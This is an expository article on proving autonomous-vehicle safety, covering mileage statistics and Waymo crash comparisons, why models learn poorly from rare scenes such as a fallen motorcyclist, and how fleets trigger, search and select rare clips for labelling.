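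The developer also has to find the missed detections. If a driverless car fails to detect a person lying in the next lane but happens to pass at a safe distance, there is no crash to report, so someone has to check the recording or another sensor has to reveal the error.

### Updates, new places and the human baseline

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same while the miles accumulate. In the discussion that Koopman joined, the engineer Les Chambers took the strictest view, that any change to a line of code or a neural network's parameters invalidates a safety claim based on past operation. He cited a worldwide outage at the internet company Cloudflare in 2019, caused by a single faulty firewall rule.

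Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reported a little over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Three months later it had reached 271.3 million, a pace of about 4 million miles a week. If Waymo updated its software weekly and the mileage count restarted with each update, a week without a death would show only that the death rate was below 75 per 100 million miles, which is nearly 70 times the human rate.

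Chambers's view is probably too strict, since an update may leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. But a developer can't determine from mileage alone how much of the old record still applies. Retraining might improve a detector on average but make it worse at recognising people lying down, and that decline could take years to show up in crash totals.

Waymo pools data from all its software releases when it compares its crashes with those of human drivers. It argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, that recent miles already make up most of the total, and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' systems when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's record so far, but it is less informative about the next release, which Waymo evaluates separately before deployment.

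Miles already driven may also be weak evidence about driving in new places. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets appreciable snow, so Waymo's record there is almost no evidence of how well its cars drive in snow.

The human baseline also varies. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that many crashes go unreported. Location matters even more. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in San Francisco have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for instance by comparing their own low-risk driving with a human average that includes high-risk driving.

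### Combining miles with prior evidence

RAND's bound is based only on how far a car has driven. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in the car before it reaches the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), which Strigini co-wrote, combines that confidence with the miles driven, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

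The developer starts by stating a limited belief. She might be 90% confident, based on her design and earlier tests, that her car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. She doesn't say how the other 10% is distributed. Many prior distributions fit her statement, and the method uses the one that gives her the lowest final confidence, so that assumptions she hasn't defended can't raise it.

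If nobody dies during the test, the worst case is simple. It puts the 90% at exactly a hundredth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate, where the car is not safe enough but is hardest to expose. Bayes' theorem then gives the miles she needs for 95% confidence:

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

Here θ is her prior confidence in the low rate ε, and p is the human rate, which she wants to show her car does not exceed. The 19 is the odds of 95 to 5, or 95/5. In the table, ε is always a hundredth of p, and only θ varies.

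| Prior confidence θ | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 75% | 171 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

When θ is 90%, the result matches the 69 million miles that *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares with RAND's 275 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that the method could make road testing feasible for developers who already have fairly high confidence. But at 50% the saving almost disappears, and at 95% the developer doesn't need to drive any test miles. The argument therefore depends mostly on the evidence for θ, and the developer has to persuade other people that 90% is justified.

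Strigini accepts this. He and Bev Littlewood argued in 1993 that test flights before an airliner's certification add almost no support to a claim of one accident per billion hours, because they total far fewer hours than that. In the discussion with Koopman, he wrote that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that how confident one can be after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how confident one could be before it.

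The method also requires many more miles than the alternatives once people have died. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 10 to 20 times as many as classical statistics or more conventional priors. The deaths are strong evidence against the belief that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver, and that belief had reduced the number of miles required. Later work tries to relax other assumptions. Strigini and colleagues have studied what earlier operation can prove after a car or its use changes, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites research on tests that may be correlated.

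Developers could build prior confidence that a system handles a fallen motorcyclist by using dummies on a test track, simulations and recordings of similar scenes. They can't do this for a kind of scene nobody has thought of, so the method doesn't remove Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling.

### What Waymo's miles can resolve

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, which is within 2% of the report's minimum mileage for deaths. Waymo drove those miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

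Waymo counts all crashes involving its cars, regardless of fault, using reports that US regulators require. It compares them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. On this basis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The figure for any injury includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about three-quarters.

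*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that driverless Waymo cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The study's data cover 2021 to 2024, although Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* gives the difference as "roughly 65 percent" and dates it to last year.

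Companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads met this standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

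The study is a useful check because Waymo's researchers didn't choose which crashes to include, although the mileage figures still came from Waymo. The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The next table converts the published rates into approximate numbers of crashes, or of deaths in the last row.

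| Outcome | Driverless miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Enough miles to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 50 million | 203 | 64 | Yes |
| Any reported injury | 271 million | 1,020 | 180 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 271 million | 58 | 3 | Yes, for all cities together |
| Death | 271 million | 3, at RAND's national rate | Not reported separately | No |

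Waymo had only three serious crashes, but human drivers would have been expected to have enough of them to make the comparison clear. A count of three would be unlikely if Waymo's long-run average were above nine, and even nine would be about 85% below the human figure. In Atlanta alone, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes, so Waymo's zero there is weak evidence of a lower crash rate.

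Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that RAND says would be needed even with no deaths, and the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) mentions fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars, though the cars did not appear to be at fault. If Waymo's cars reduced deaths by 80% and RAND's national death rate were the right benchmark, Waymo would need 580 million miles to show the reduction. At its current pace, it would reach that total around the end of 2027. A fair comparison would need a death rate for the same streets, and it would still cover driving in mostly mild weather.

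### Why the average hides the rare scene

At the illustrative rate of one person lying in the road per million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered about 271 such people. If the cars had handled every encounter safely, the zero-failure bound would put their failure rate in such encounters below about 1.1%. That bound would apply only if the many software releases used over those miles could be treated as one system.

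Waymo's fleet could handle a rarer scene badly every time without changing its average crash rate much. If the scene occurred once per 100 million miles, the fleet would have met it about three times. Three more injury crashes would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, compared with human drivers, from 82.1% to 81.8%. If all three caused serious injuries, the reduction in serious crashes would still be 90%, down from 95%.

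Waymo argues that its cars now regularly meet challenging situations, such as a pedestrian suddenly appearing from behind a parked car, and that its crash rates would be higher if the cars couldn't handle many of them. This is a good argument for situations common enough to affect the overall crash rate, but it doesn't apply to the three encounters in the example.

The company's own figures vary widely even between broad types of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 96%. For front-to-rear collisions, the numbers were 88 and 169, a reduction of 48%. Each category covers a wide range of scenes, and neither figure shows how the car would respond to a rider lying across its lane.

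Some failures don't cause crashes. Streetsblog points out that crash statistics leave out robotaxis that block emergency responders or pass school buses when they shouldn't. To estimate how well its cars handle fallen riders, Waymo would have to count how many the cars encountered and check what they did each time, including when nobody was hurt.

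## Why do models learn little from rare examples?

Once a fleet has recorded a fallen motorcyclist, the developer still has to get a model to learn from the recording. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the correct labels. Training usually aims to minimise the average loss over all training examples. At each step, the training software calculates the gradient for a batch of examples, which shows how the batch's average loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

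Because the loss is an average, a kind of scene with probability p adds only p times the model's loss on that scene. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye give the example of a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic. Even if the model fails on him every time, he adds only on the order of p to the average. Suppose one image in a million shows such a rider, and the model's loss is 10 on those images and 0.01 on all others. Those images then add 0.00001 to an average of about 0.01. Fixing the failure completely would improve the average by 0.1%, which a developer could easily mistake for chance variation between training runs.

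The software estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the error in that estimate can be much larger than the rider's contribution. That contribution is weak, but it might still be enough for the model to learn from if it were steady.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put this into a theorem. They divide the training examples into normal events A and critical events B, where B makes up a share ρ of the total. Let X be the gradient that a single example produces for one parameter. They assume that the normal events cancel out on average:

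E[X · 1_A] = 0

Here 1_A equals 1 for a normal event and 0 for a critical one, and 1_B is the reverse. The developer can estimate the true gradient μ from n examples in two ways:

μ₁ = (1/n) × Σ Xᵢ

μ₂ = (1/n) × Σ (Xᵢ · 1_B)

The first estimate is the one used in ordinary training. The second sets the contribution of every normal event to zero but still divides by n. Both are correct on average because the normal events' contributions average zero. But the first also includes the random variation in those contributions, and under one further assumption, its variance is at least 1/ρ times that of the second.

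For a single example, the variance of the second estimator is E[X² · 1_B] − μ². We also assume that X² is independent of whether the event is critical, so E[X² · 1_B] equals ρE[X²]. The variance is then ρE[X²] − μ², which is at most ρ(E[X²] − μ²), or ρ times the variance of the first estimator.

With ρ = 10⁻⁶, ordinary training has a million times the variance, or a thousand times the standard deviation. Suppose each normal event pushes a parameter by +1 or −1 at random, and each fallen rider pushes it by +1. In a million examples, the normal pushes typically add up to about a thousand in one direction or the other, while the roughly one rider adds +1. It would take about 10¹² examples, including a million riders, for the riders' total to match the typical size of the normal total. If the developer could set the normal pushes to zero, a million examples with one rider would be enough to move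 the parameter in the right direction.

In the journal version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) define rarity as r = −log₁₀(ρ) and say that the variance grows exponentially with r. Exponential growth sounds worse than it is here, since 10^r is just 1/ρ. They also argue that the shape of the distribution isn't essential to the problem. A single kind of critical event at a rate of one in a million is enough to cause it, whereas Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling requires very many kinds.

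### How plausible are the assumptions?

The independence assumption requires gradients to be as large on average for normal scenes as for critical ones. Liu and Feng defend this assumption for the start of training, when the parameters are random and the model is wrong about nearly everything. Later, the model handles normal scenes well, so their gradients shrink, but a rider it fails to recognise can still produce a large gradient.

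If a is the average of X² for normal events and b is the average for critical events, ordinary training has about 1 + a/(ρb) times the variance. With ρ = 10⁻⁶ and equal averages, the factor is about a million. If normal gradients are typically a hundred times smaller than critical ones, a/b is 10⁻⁴ and the factor falls to about 100. If they are a thousand times smaller, it falls to 2.

The other condition, that normal events cancel out, is most plausible late in training, whereas the previous one is most plausible early. At the beginning of training, a model still has a lot to learn from ordinary scenes about what roads and people look like. The gradients from these scenes average zero only once the model has learned what it can from them.

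Liu and Feng say that neither has to hold exactly. Their example is also a different task, in which a model learns to make simulated vehicles drive dangerously around a car under test. Such a model learns almost nothing from uneventful driving. A detector, however, can learn about helmets, jackets and arms from an upright motorcyclist, which may help it recognise one lying down. The million-fold penalty is probably too pessimistic for most perception tasks. It could still apply late in training if normal scenes keep producing large gradients that cancel one another, for instance because their labels are ambiguous.

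### Why near misses belong in B

If the aim is to lower the crash rate, B has to include every event that carries information about crashes. That includes near misses, so the 2022 version warns against defining B as crashes alone. Suppose two cars come round the same bend and find the same fallen rider. One brakes in time, and the other brakes half a second later and hits him. The developer can use the crash to penalise late braking and the near miss to reward braking in time. If she discarded the near misses, she would be setting useful gradients to zero, and her second estimator would no longer be right on average.

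Parts of a crash recording don't belong in B either. The minute before the motorcycle wobbles is normal driving, so labelling it critical would bring back the scatter she was trying to remove.

### Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, construct an artificial problem in which the noise from common scenes never fades. Nine out of ten examples belong to one common type with two equally correct labels, much as a driver might pass an obstacle on either side. Each of these examples is given only one of the two labels, chosen at random. The remaining tenth belong to rare types, each with a single correct label, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. They train a network with one hidden layer, updating it after every example.

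To learn a rare type with probability p, the network has to move its parameters in a particular direction. Every example of that type moves them the right way, so after T steps the signal is about pT. The common examples push at random. In a space of d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random push lies along any given direction, and T random pushes add up to about √T rather than T. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), which gives

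signal / noise ≈ pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

This ratio has to reach about 1 before the network learns the rare type reliably, so

T ≈ 1 / (d × p²)

With d = 1, T is 10¹², the number of examples in the illustration of Liu and Feng's theorem. More dimensions reduce T, because random pushes rarely line up with the direction that matters. For p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10⁴, T is 10⁸. The developer would expect to wait 10⁶ steps to see one rider, so the noise raises the requirement from one rider to about a hundred.

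The formula is useful only when p is below 1/d. At p = 10⁻³ and d = 10⁴, it gives a minimum of 100 steps, but the rare type would probably not appear in that many steps. Seeing one example takes about 1,000 steps, so that is the real minimum.

To find how quickly the overall error falls, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua apply the formula to a Zipf tail, where the kind at rank i has probability p proportional to i^−β. If the network has learned every kind down to rank i, its error ε is roughly the total probability of the rest, which is proportional to i^−(β−1). Rearranging gives i ∝ ε^(−1/(β−1)), and therefore p ∝ ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this into T ≈ 1/(d × p²) gives

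T ∝ ε^(−2β/(β−1)), so ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

This exponent is half of (β−1)/β, the exponent for developers who can fix any kind of surprise after seeing it once. Halving the exponent squares the factor by which the data must grow for a given improvement.

| Tail exponent β | Data to halve the error, if one example is enough | Data to halve the error, with Mobileye's noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
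| 1.25 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 4.2 million times |

### Does the argument carry over to real training?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse, because noise would compound from layer to layer. In their construction, each rare type has its own direction and an arbitrary label, so learning one type doesn't help the network predict the label of another. But real rare scenes share features such as helmets, wheels and limbs, so a deeper network could plausibly do better by learning these from common scenes and reusing them.

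The ambiguous labels are realistic for a model that imitates human drivers, since people make different reasonable choices in the same situation. A box around a parked car is much less ambiguous. Once a detector finds such cars confidently, they produce little gradient and most of the noise disappears. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua partly accept this, since they list extra perception tasks among the ways to improve the signal. Their argument is therefore stronger for end-to-end driving models, which go straight from sensor data to a path, than for object detectors.

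They also assume plain gradient descent, whereas many developers use Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a modified version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes. The modified version added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half the data, while Adam made progress on both the new and original classes.

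Noise can't explain that failure, because Kunstner and colleagues calculated the gradient from the whole dataset at every step. In a simplified model, they show that the distance left to travel for a class with frequency π, after t steps of size α, is proportional to

(1 − απ)^t

With π = 10⁻⁶ and α = 1, it takes about 690,000 steps to cover half the distance. A much larger step size would make training unstable on the common classes. Adam largely avoids this slow progress because it still takes reasonably large steps for parameters with small gradients.

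However, Adam may not solve Mobileye's problem. It scales the signal and the noise in a parameter by the same amount, so noise from ambiguous common scenes could still outweigh the signal from a rare one. Kunstner and colleagues measured how well the models fitted their training images, and a model that has fitted five images of a fallen rider may not recognise a new one.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also misstate an exponent in their evidence from real models. Their formula gives an exponent of 0.1 when β = 1.25, and they compare this with the "Chinchilla law" for language models, whose exponent they say is below 0.1. The 2022 Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, reported exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for training data, plus a constant loss that remains however large both are. Exponents below 0.1 appear in a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan and colleagues,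 which reported about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, with no such constant.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that with an exponent of 0.1, cutting the loss a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times as much data. With an exponent of 0.28, cutting the removable part of the loss a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much. Both papers measured how well models predict text, so neither gives the right exponent for driving. Even if the exponent for driving were measured at 0.1, that wouldn't confirm the noise argument, because a heavier tail with β = 1.11 gives the same exponent if one example of each kind is enough to learn it.

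### The case for scaling

Mobileye also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it promotes training on the failures its Meteor tool finds as the alternative to collecting more data. Others are more optimistic that more data and larger models will help. Ten times as much driving should contain about ten times as many fallen riders, even if no one has thought to look for them, and a larger model may learn features that carry over from one rare scene to another.

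In 2025, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo reported that the performance of models that predict traffic and plan a path, trained on about 500,000 hours of driving, improved as a power law with the amount of computation. Performance improved both in comparisons with recorded driving and in closed-loop simulation, where the model's decisions affect what happens next. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also from 2025, tested an imitation-learning system in closed-loop simulation to estimate how much extra data a developer needs for a chosen improvement.

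These results are good evidence that more data still helps, but an improving average can hide failures in rare scenes, just as a low crash rate can. Which data the developer adds also matters. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios to a training set was more effective than adding scenarios at random. This gives Mobileye's argument some support, although it doesn't show that the extra benefit came from a better signal-to-noise ratio.

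### How well detectors learn rare classes

The effect of rarity on perception is easier to measure, because public datasets label objects by class. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) retrained several detectors on all 18 classes of nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 city driving scenes recorded with lidar and cameras. The most common class has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the rarest. The researchers called classes with more than 50,000 objects "many", those with 5,000 to 50,000 "medium", and those with fewer "few".

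Their score is mean average precision. For each class, average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found). A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the object's centre, and the score is averaged over distance limits from half a metre to 4 metres. A perfect detector would score 100.

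The table shows their results for CenterPoint, which detects objects from lidar data. It also shows results from *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which combines lidar and cameras with models trained on much larger image collections.

| Detector | Many | Medium | Few | All 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, retrained (Peri and colleagues) | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| With a class hierarchy | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 | 40.4 |
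| With a hierarchy and camera filtering | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| FOMO-3D (Yang and colleagues) | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 | 54.6 |

*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, the revised version of Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), reports a higher overall score of 57.0. Its method combines the outputs of separate lidar and camera detectors, so each detector can learn from any data available for its sensor. Ma and colleagues also tested CCF, a 2026 detector that wasn't designed for rare classes. It scored 79.8 on common classes and only 9.2 on rare ones, so good results on cars and adults are weak evidence that a detector can recognize strollers.

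These gaps come partly from rarity and partly from how little lidar records of some objects. A child or a stroller reflects few laser pulses, and Peri and colleagues think even a person would struggle to identify some of these objects from lidar alone. *GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) compared how rare ten nuScenes classes are with how difficult their lidar shapes are, and found almost no correlation. Bicycles and trailers are both uncommon, but the average bicycle has 17 lidar points and the average trailer 240. More training examples can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded, which may be why adding cameras helps so much.

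The class hierarchy in the table lets related classes share examples. The detector is trained to label a stroller as a stroller, as a member of the pedestrian group and as an object, so the more common classes in the group help it learn features that strollers share. For CenterPoint, this raised the score for every group, and the score for strollers rose from 4.3 to 8.7. But the score for children stayed at 0.1, and with another lidar detector, PointPillars, the score for rare classes fell from 3.4 to 2.9.

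Camera filtering discards lidar detections that have no camera detection nearby. It removes many false alarms, and it raised the scores to 31.6 for strollers and 5.3 for children. Peri and colleagues also tried a more forgiving score, which was 15.2 for children. This score does not penalize the detector for labeling an adult as a child, but it gives no credit for labeling a child as an adult. For safety, the developer would also want to know how many children the detector failed to detect under any label.

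### Repeating and reweighting rare examples

Rare examples have more influence on the average if the model sees them more often. CBGS, a widely used method for lidar, does this by repeating recordings that contain rare classes and pasting copies of rare objects into other scenes. Ma and colleagues say that it works well for classes of medium frequency, such as bicycles, but brings no significant improvement for the rarest, such as debris and strollers.

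Resampling can also cause false alarms by making the detector overestimate how common rare objects are. Some developers therefore turn it off near the end of training, so that the model finishes on data with realistic class frequencies. Peri and colleagues turned it off for the last 5 of 20 passes through the data. With CenterPoint, the score for rare classes rose from 4.3 to 7.4, but the score for common classes fell from 77.1 to 73.8. With PointPillars, scores fell for every group of classes, including a drop of 12 points for common classes.

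Ahmed and colleagues tried to choose more carefully what to repeat. They give each class a weight

r = exp(α × q × (1 + β × G))

where q increases with the rarity of the class and G with the difficulty of its lidar shape. The settings α and β control the overall strength and the influence of shape (this β has nothing to do with the Zipf exponent). Including shape raises the weight for bicycles from 2.58 to 5.61, while the weight for cars goes only from 1.29 to 1.49.

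Over four pairs of training runs, the average gain was 0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.6. The score for bicycles rose in all four pairs, in one case from 30.6 to 35.9. Scores for the common classes, cars and pedestrians, did not fall in any pair.

This result is small but fairly encouraging, though the test used only the ten standard nuScenes classes, which leave out strollers and debris and merge children with adults. Even bicycles, the rarest of the ten, have more than 8,000 labelled examples. Ahmed and colleagues credit the improvement to shape because resampling by frequency alone gave the same overall score as no resampling, to four decimal places, in both runs where they compared the two. Training on a different mix of recordings would normally change the fourth decimal, so it is worth checking that the frequency-only sampler was working.

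The gain also didn't carry over reliably to KITTI, an older driving dataset. Averaged over three runs, pedestrians gained 0.7 points and cyclists lost 0.2. The training data had only 734 cyclists in 514 recordings, and Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the method concentrated too heavily on those few recordings. A repeated image shows the same cyclist in the same light, with the same cars and buildings behind, and the model may memorise it.

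Loss reweighting gives rare examples more weight in the loss without changing how often they are sampled. Kunstner and colleagues found that it can help gradient descent fit rare classes, but they note that it changes the training objective. Yang and colleagues report that resampling and reweighting have both had limited success, often with worse performance on common classes.

Large weights are also dangerous when some labels are wrong. Suppose a developer has one real fallen rider per million images and gives that class a weight of a million, so that it counts about as much as everything else put together. If annotators have wrongly labelled ten other images per million as fallen riders, ten-elevenths of the class's weight goes to mistakes. Liu and Feng say in the journal version of their paper that existing remedies usually handle imbalances below about 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical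 perception often involves more than a million to 1. The second figure is less well supported, because for a similar figure their 2022 version cites RAND's study of test mileage, which counted miles between crashes, not labelled objects.

### Learning rare classes from other data

In these studies, rare classes gained the most from data in which they weren't so rare. Yang and colleagues used OWL, a vision-language model trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text, to find objects in the camera images. When they replaced it with a detector trained on driving images with roughly the same class frequencies as nuScenes, the score for rare classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2, while the score for common classes hardly changed. This fits the explanation that a lack of varied examples had held back detection of rare classes, although OWL also differs from its replacement in design and size.

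FOMO-3D still scores only 29.8 for children, compared with 90.7 for adults. It is also too slow to run in a moving car, so Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings and eventually training smaller, faster models to reproduce its results. *SemLT3D* (2026) reports consistent gains from a related approach, transferring knowledge of what classes mean into camera-only detectors.

Web images are likely to help most with objects that are common elsewhere but scarce in driving data, such as strollers. They may include very few motorcyclists lying in a lane and facing traffic. The class scores wouldn't show that gap, because a rider lying in the road would be in the same class as a great many upright adults.

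## How are rare scenes found in recorded driving data?

A developer who needs more clips of fallen motorcyclists may already have some in her fleet's recordings. For example, 10 of her 10 million ten-second clips might show one. Search software that finds 90% of these clips and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would return 9 of the 10, along with about 10,000 clips of tarpaulins, cardboard boxes and people kneeling beside parked cars.

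The precision of this search is

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of all clips that show a rider, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. The result is 0.09%. Perfect recall would find only one more rider, whereas cutting F to one in a million would return 9 riders and about 10 false alarms.

Even this imprecise search cuts the viewing time from nearly 28,000 hours for all 10 million clips to about 28 hours for the 10,000 it selects. A second filter with the same error rates could leave 8 riders and 10 false alarms if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but some would probably overlap, since a tarpaulin shaped like a person can fool both. The rider that the first search missed is harder to recover because nobody watches the rejected clips.

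### From the road to the training set

The 10 million clips are already a selection, because a fleet produces far too much data to keep it all. A car with a full set of automated-driving sensors can produce 2.5 gigabytes a second, or 9 terabytes an hour, according to *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams* (Reis, Rigoll et al., 2025).

Suppose a person driving one of the fleet's cars comes round the bend and brakes hard for the fallen rider. The scene reaches the training set in six steps:

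1. **Trigger.** Software in the car notices that the deceleration has crossed a threshold. It saves the last few seconds from a temporary buffer and keeps recording for a few more.
2. **Upload.** The car sends the clip to the developer's servers.
3. **Search.** The clip joins millions of others that show hard braking, and the developer searches them for people on the ground.
4. **Human check.** A reviewer confirms that the clip shows a rider and removes near-duplicates.
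5. **Labelling.** Annotators mark the rider in each frame. If their instructions don't cover a rider separated from his motorcycle, the developer has to write a new rule.
6. **Retraining.** She trains the model with the new clips, tests it on riders from other encounters, and checks that it hasn't become worse at ordinary scenes.

Losses compound from step to step. If the trigger captures half of all fallen riders, the search finds 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 95% of the ones found, only about 43% of all fallen riders reach the annotators.

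Tesla described a similar loop in 2021. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a neural network ran in the cars in shadow mode, making predictions without controlling anything, and the cars logged its mistakes. Engineers used the logged mistakes to build a training set of about a million ten-second clips, or some 2,800 hours. The blog Dynamically Typed reported that the fleet was then running 221 triggers, all written by hand.

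In *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026) define a trigger as a true-or-false formula that combines simpler tests of the scene and the car's own state, such as "a person is in view" and "speed is above 30 km/h". Writing triggers by hand is slow, so they had a language model write them from plain-language requests. The model had to use a small, restricted language, which made its triggers more consistent and faster to run than triggers written as free-form code, with comparable detection performance.

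### What the main triggers miss

*From Big Data to Fast Data* by Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) sorts triggers that use only the current data into three types. Rule-based triggers apply thresholds to raw signals, semantic triggers detect recognisable things such as a person, and error-based triggers detect a gap between what the system predicted and what happened. Of the four common triggers in the table, hard braking is rule-based and the shadow-mode comparison is error-based.

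| Trigger | What sets it off | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Deceleration above a threshold | A rider whom the driver steers around gently or never notices | Braking late for a red light |
| Driver takeover | The driver overrides the assistance system | The same riders, and any met while the system is off | Taking over to make a turn |
| Shadow-mode disagreement | The software would have driven differently from the driver | Perception errors that don't change the planned path, and mistakes that both make | Two equally good ways to pass an obstacle |
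| Sensor or model disagreement | One detects an object that another doesn't | Objects that all of them miss | Spray or a reflection that only one sensor registers |

Most takeovers are routine. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. Reviewers removed turns, lane changes, stops for lights and signs, and unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers, or 38%. Even in these, a cautious driver may have braked when the system would have handled the situation.

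When a recording starts and ends also matters. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system disengaged, so a clip that starts at disengagement often misses the start of the takeover. A clip that ends there may miss the most dangerous moment. For 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, its lowest value was smaller in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

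Shadow mode can miss detection errors that don't change the software's planned path. If the software mistakes the rider for a cardboard box but would still steer around him, its path matches the driver's and the car records nothing. The developer could compare what the software detected as well as how it would have driven, but that requires a more reliable account of what was on the road. One source is a larger model that runs offline. For labelling, Tesla used very large networks that were too slow to run in the car, along with human annotators and older radar sensors.

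Selection rules applied after upload can have the same gap. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score 30-second clips from 1 to 10, and a clip with a rare object scores high only if the object changes how the car drives. This rule suits a dataset about driving decisions, but for perception it could reject especially useful clips, such as one in which the car passes a rider without reacting because it never detected him.

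### Choosing what to label by uncertainty

Labelling is expensive, so developers also try to choose the images from which the model will learn most. In active learning, the model helps to make that choice. A common method trains several detectors separately and looks for images on which they disagree. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, built such a system at the chipmaker NVIDIA. One of their scores is the mutual information,

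MI = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where p is each detector's probability that an object is present at a given position, and H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose six detectors all give a 50% probability that a dark shape is a person. Each prediction is as uncertain as possible, but all six are the same, so the mutual information (MI) is zero. More labels may not help, because the image probably contains too little information. If three detectors instead give 99% and the other three give 1%, each prediction is nearly certain but the two groups conflict, and MI is 0.92 out of a possible 1. In this case, labeling the image could resolve the conflict.

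In one experiment, Haussmann and colleagues began with 100,000 labelled images and added 200,000 at a time from a pool of 847,000. After three rounds, the model trained on images chosen by active learning scored 73.2 on a weighted average precision, compared with 69.2 for random selection and 69.0 for a model trained on the whole pool. Active learning used 402,000 distinct images instead of 700,000, or 43% fewer.

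Some of that gain came from repeating difficult images, because this version could choose images it had already used. When the system could choose only new images, its lead over random selection was 3.2 points after the first round but only 0.3 after the third, by which time both methods had used most of the pool.

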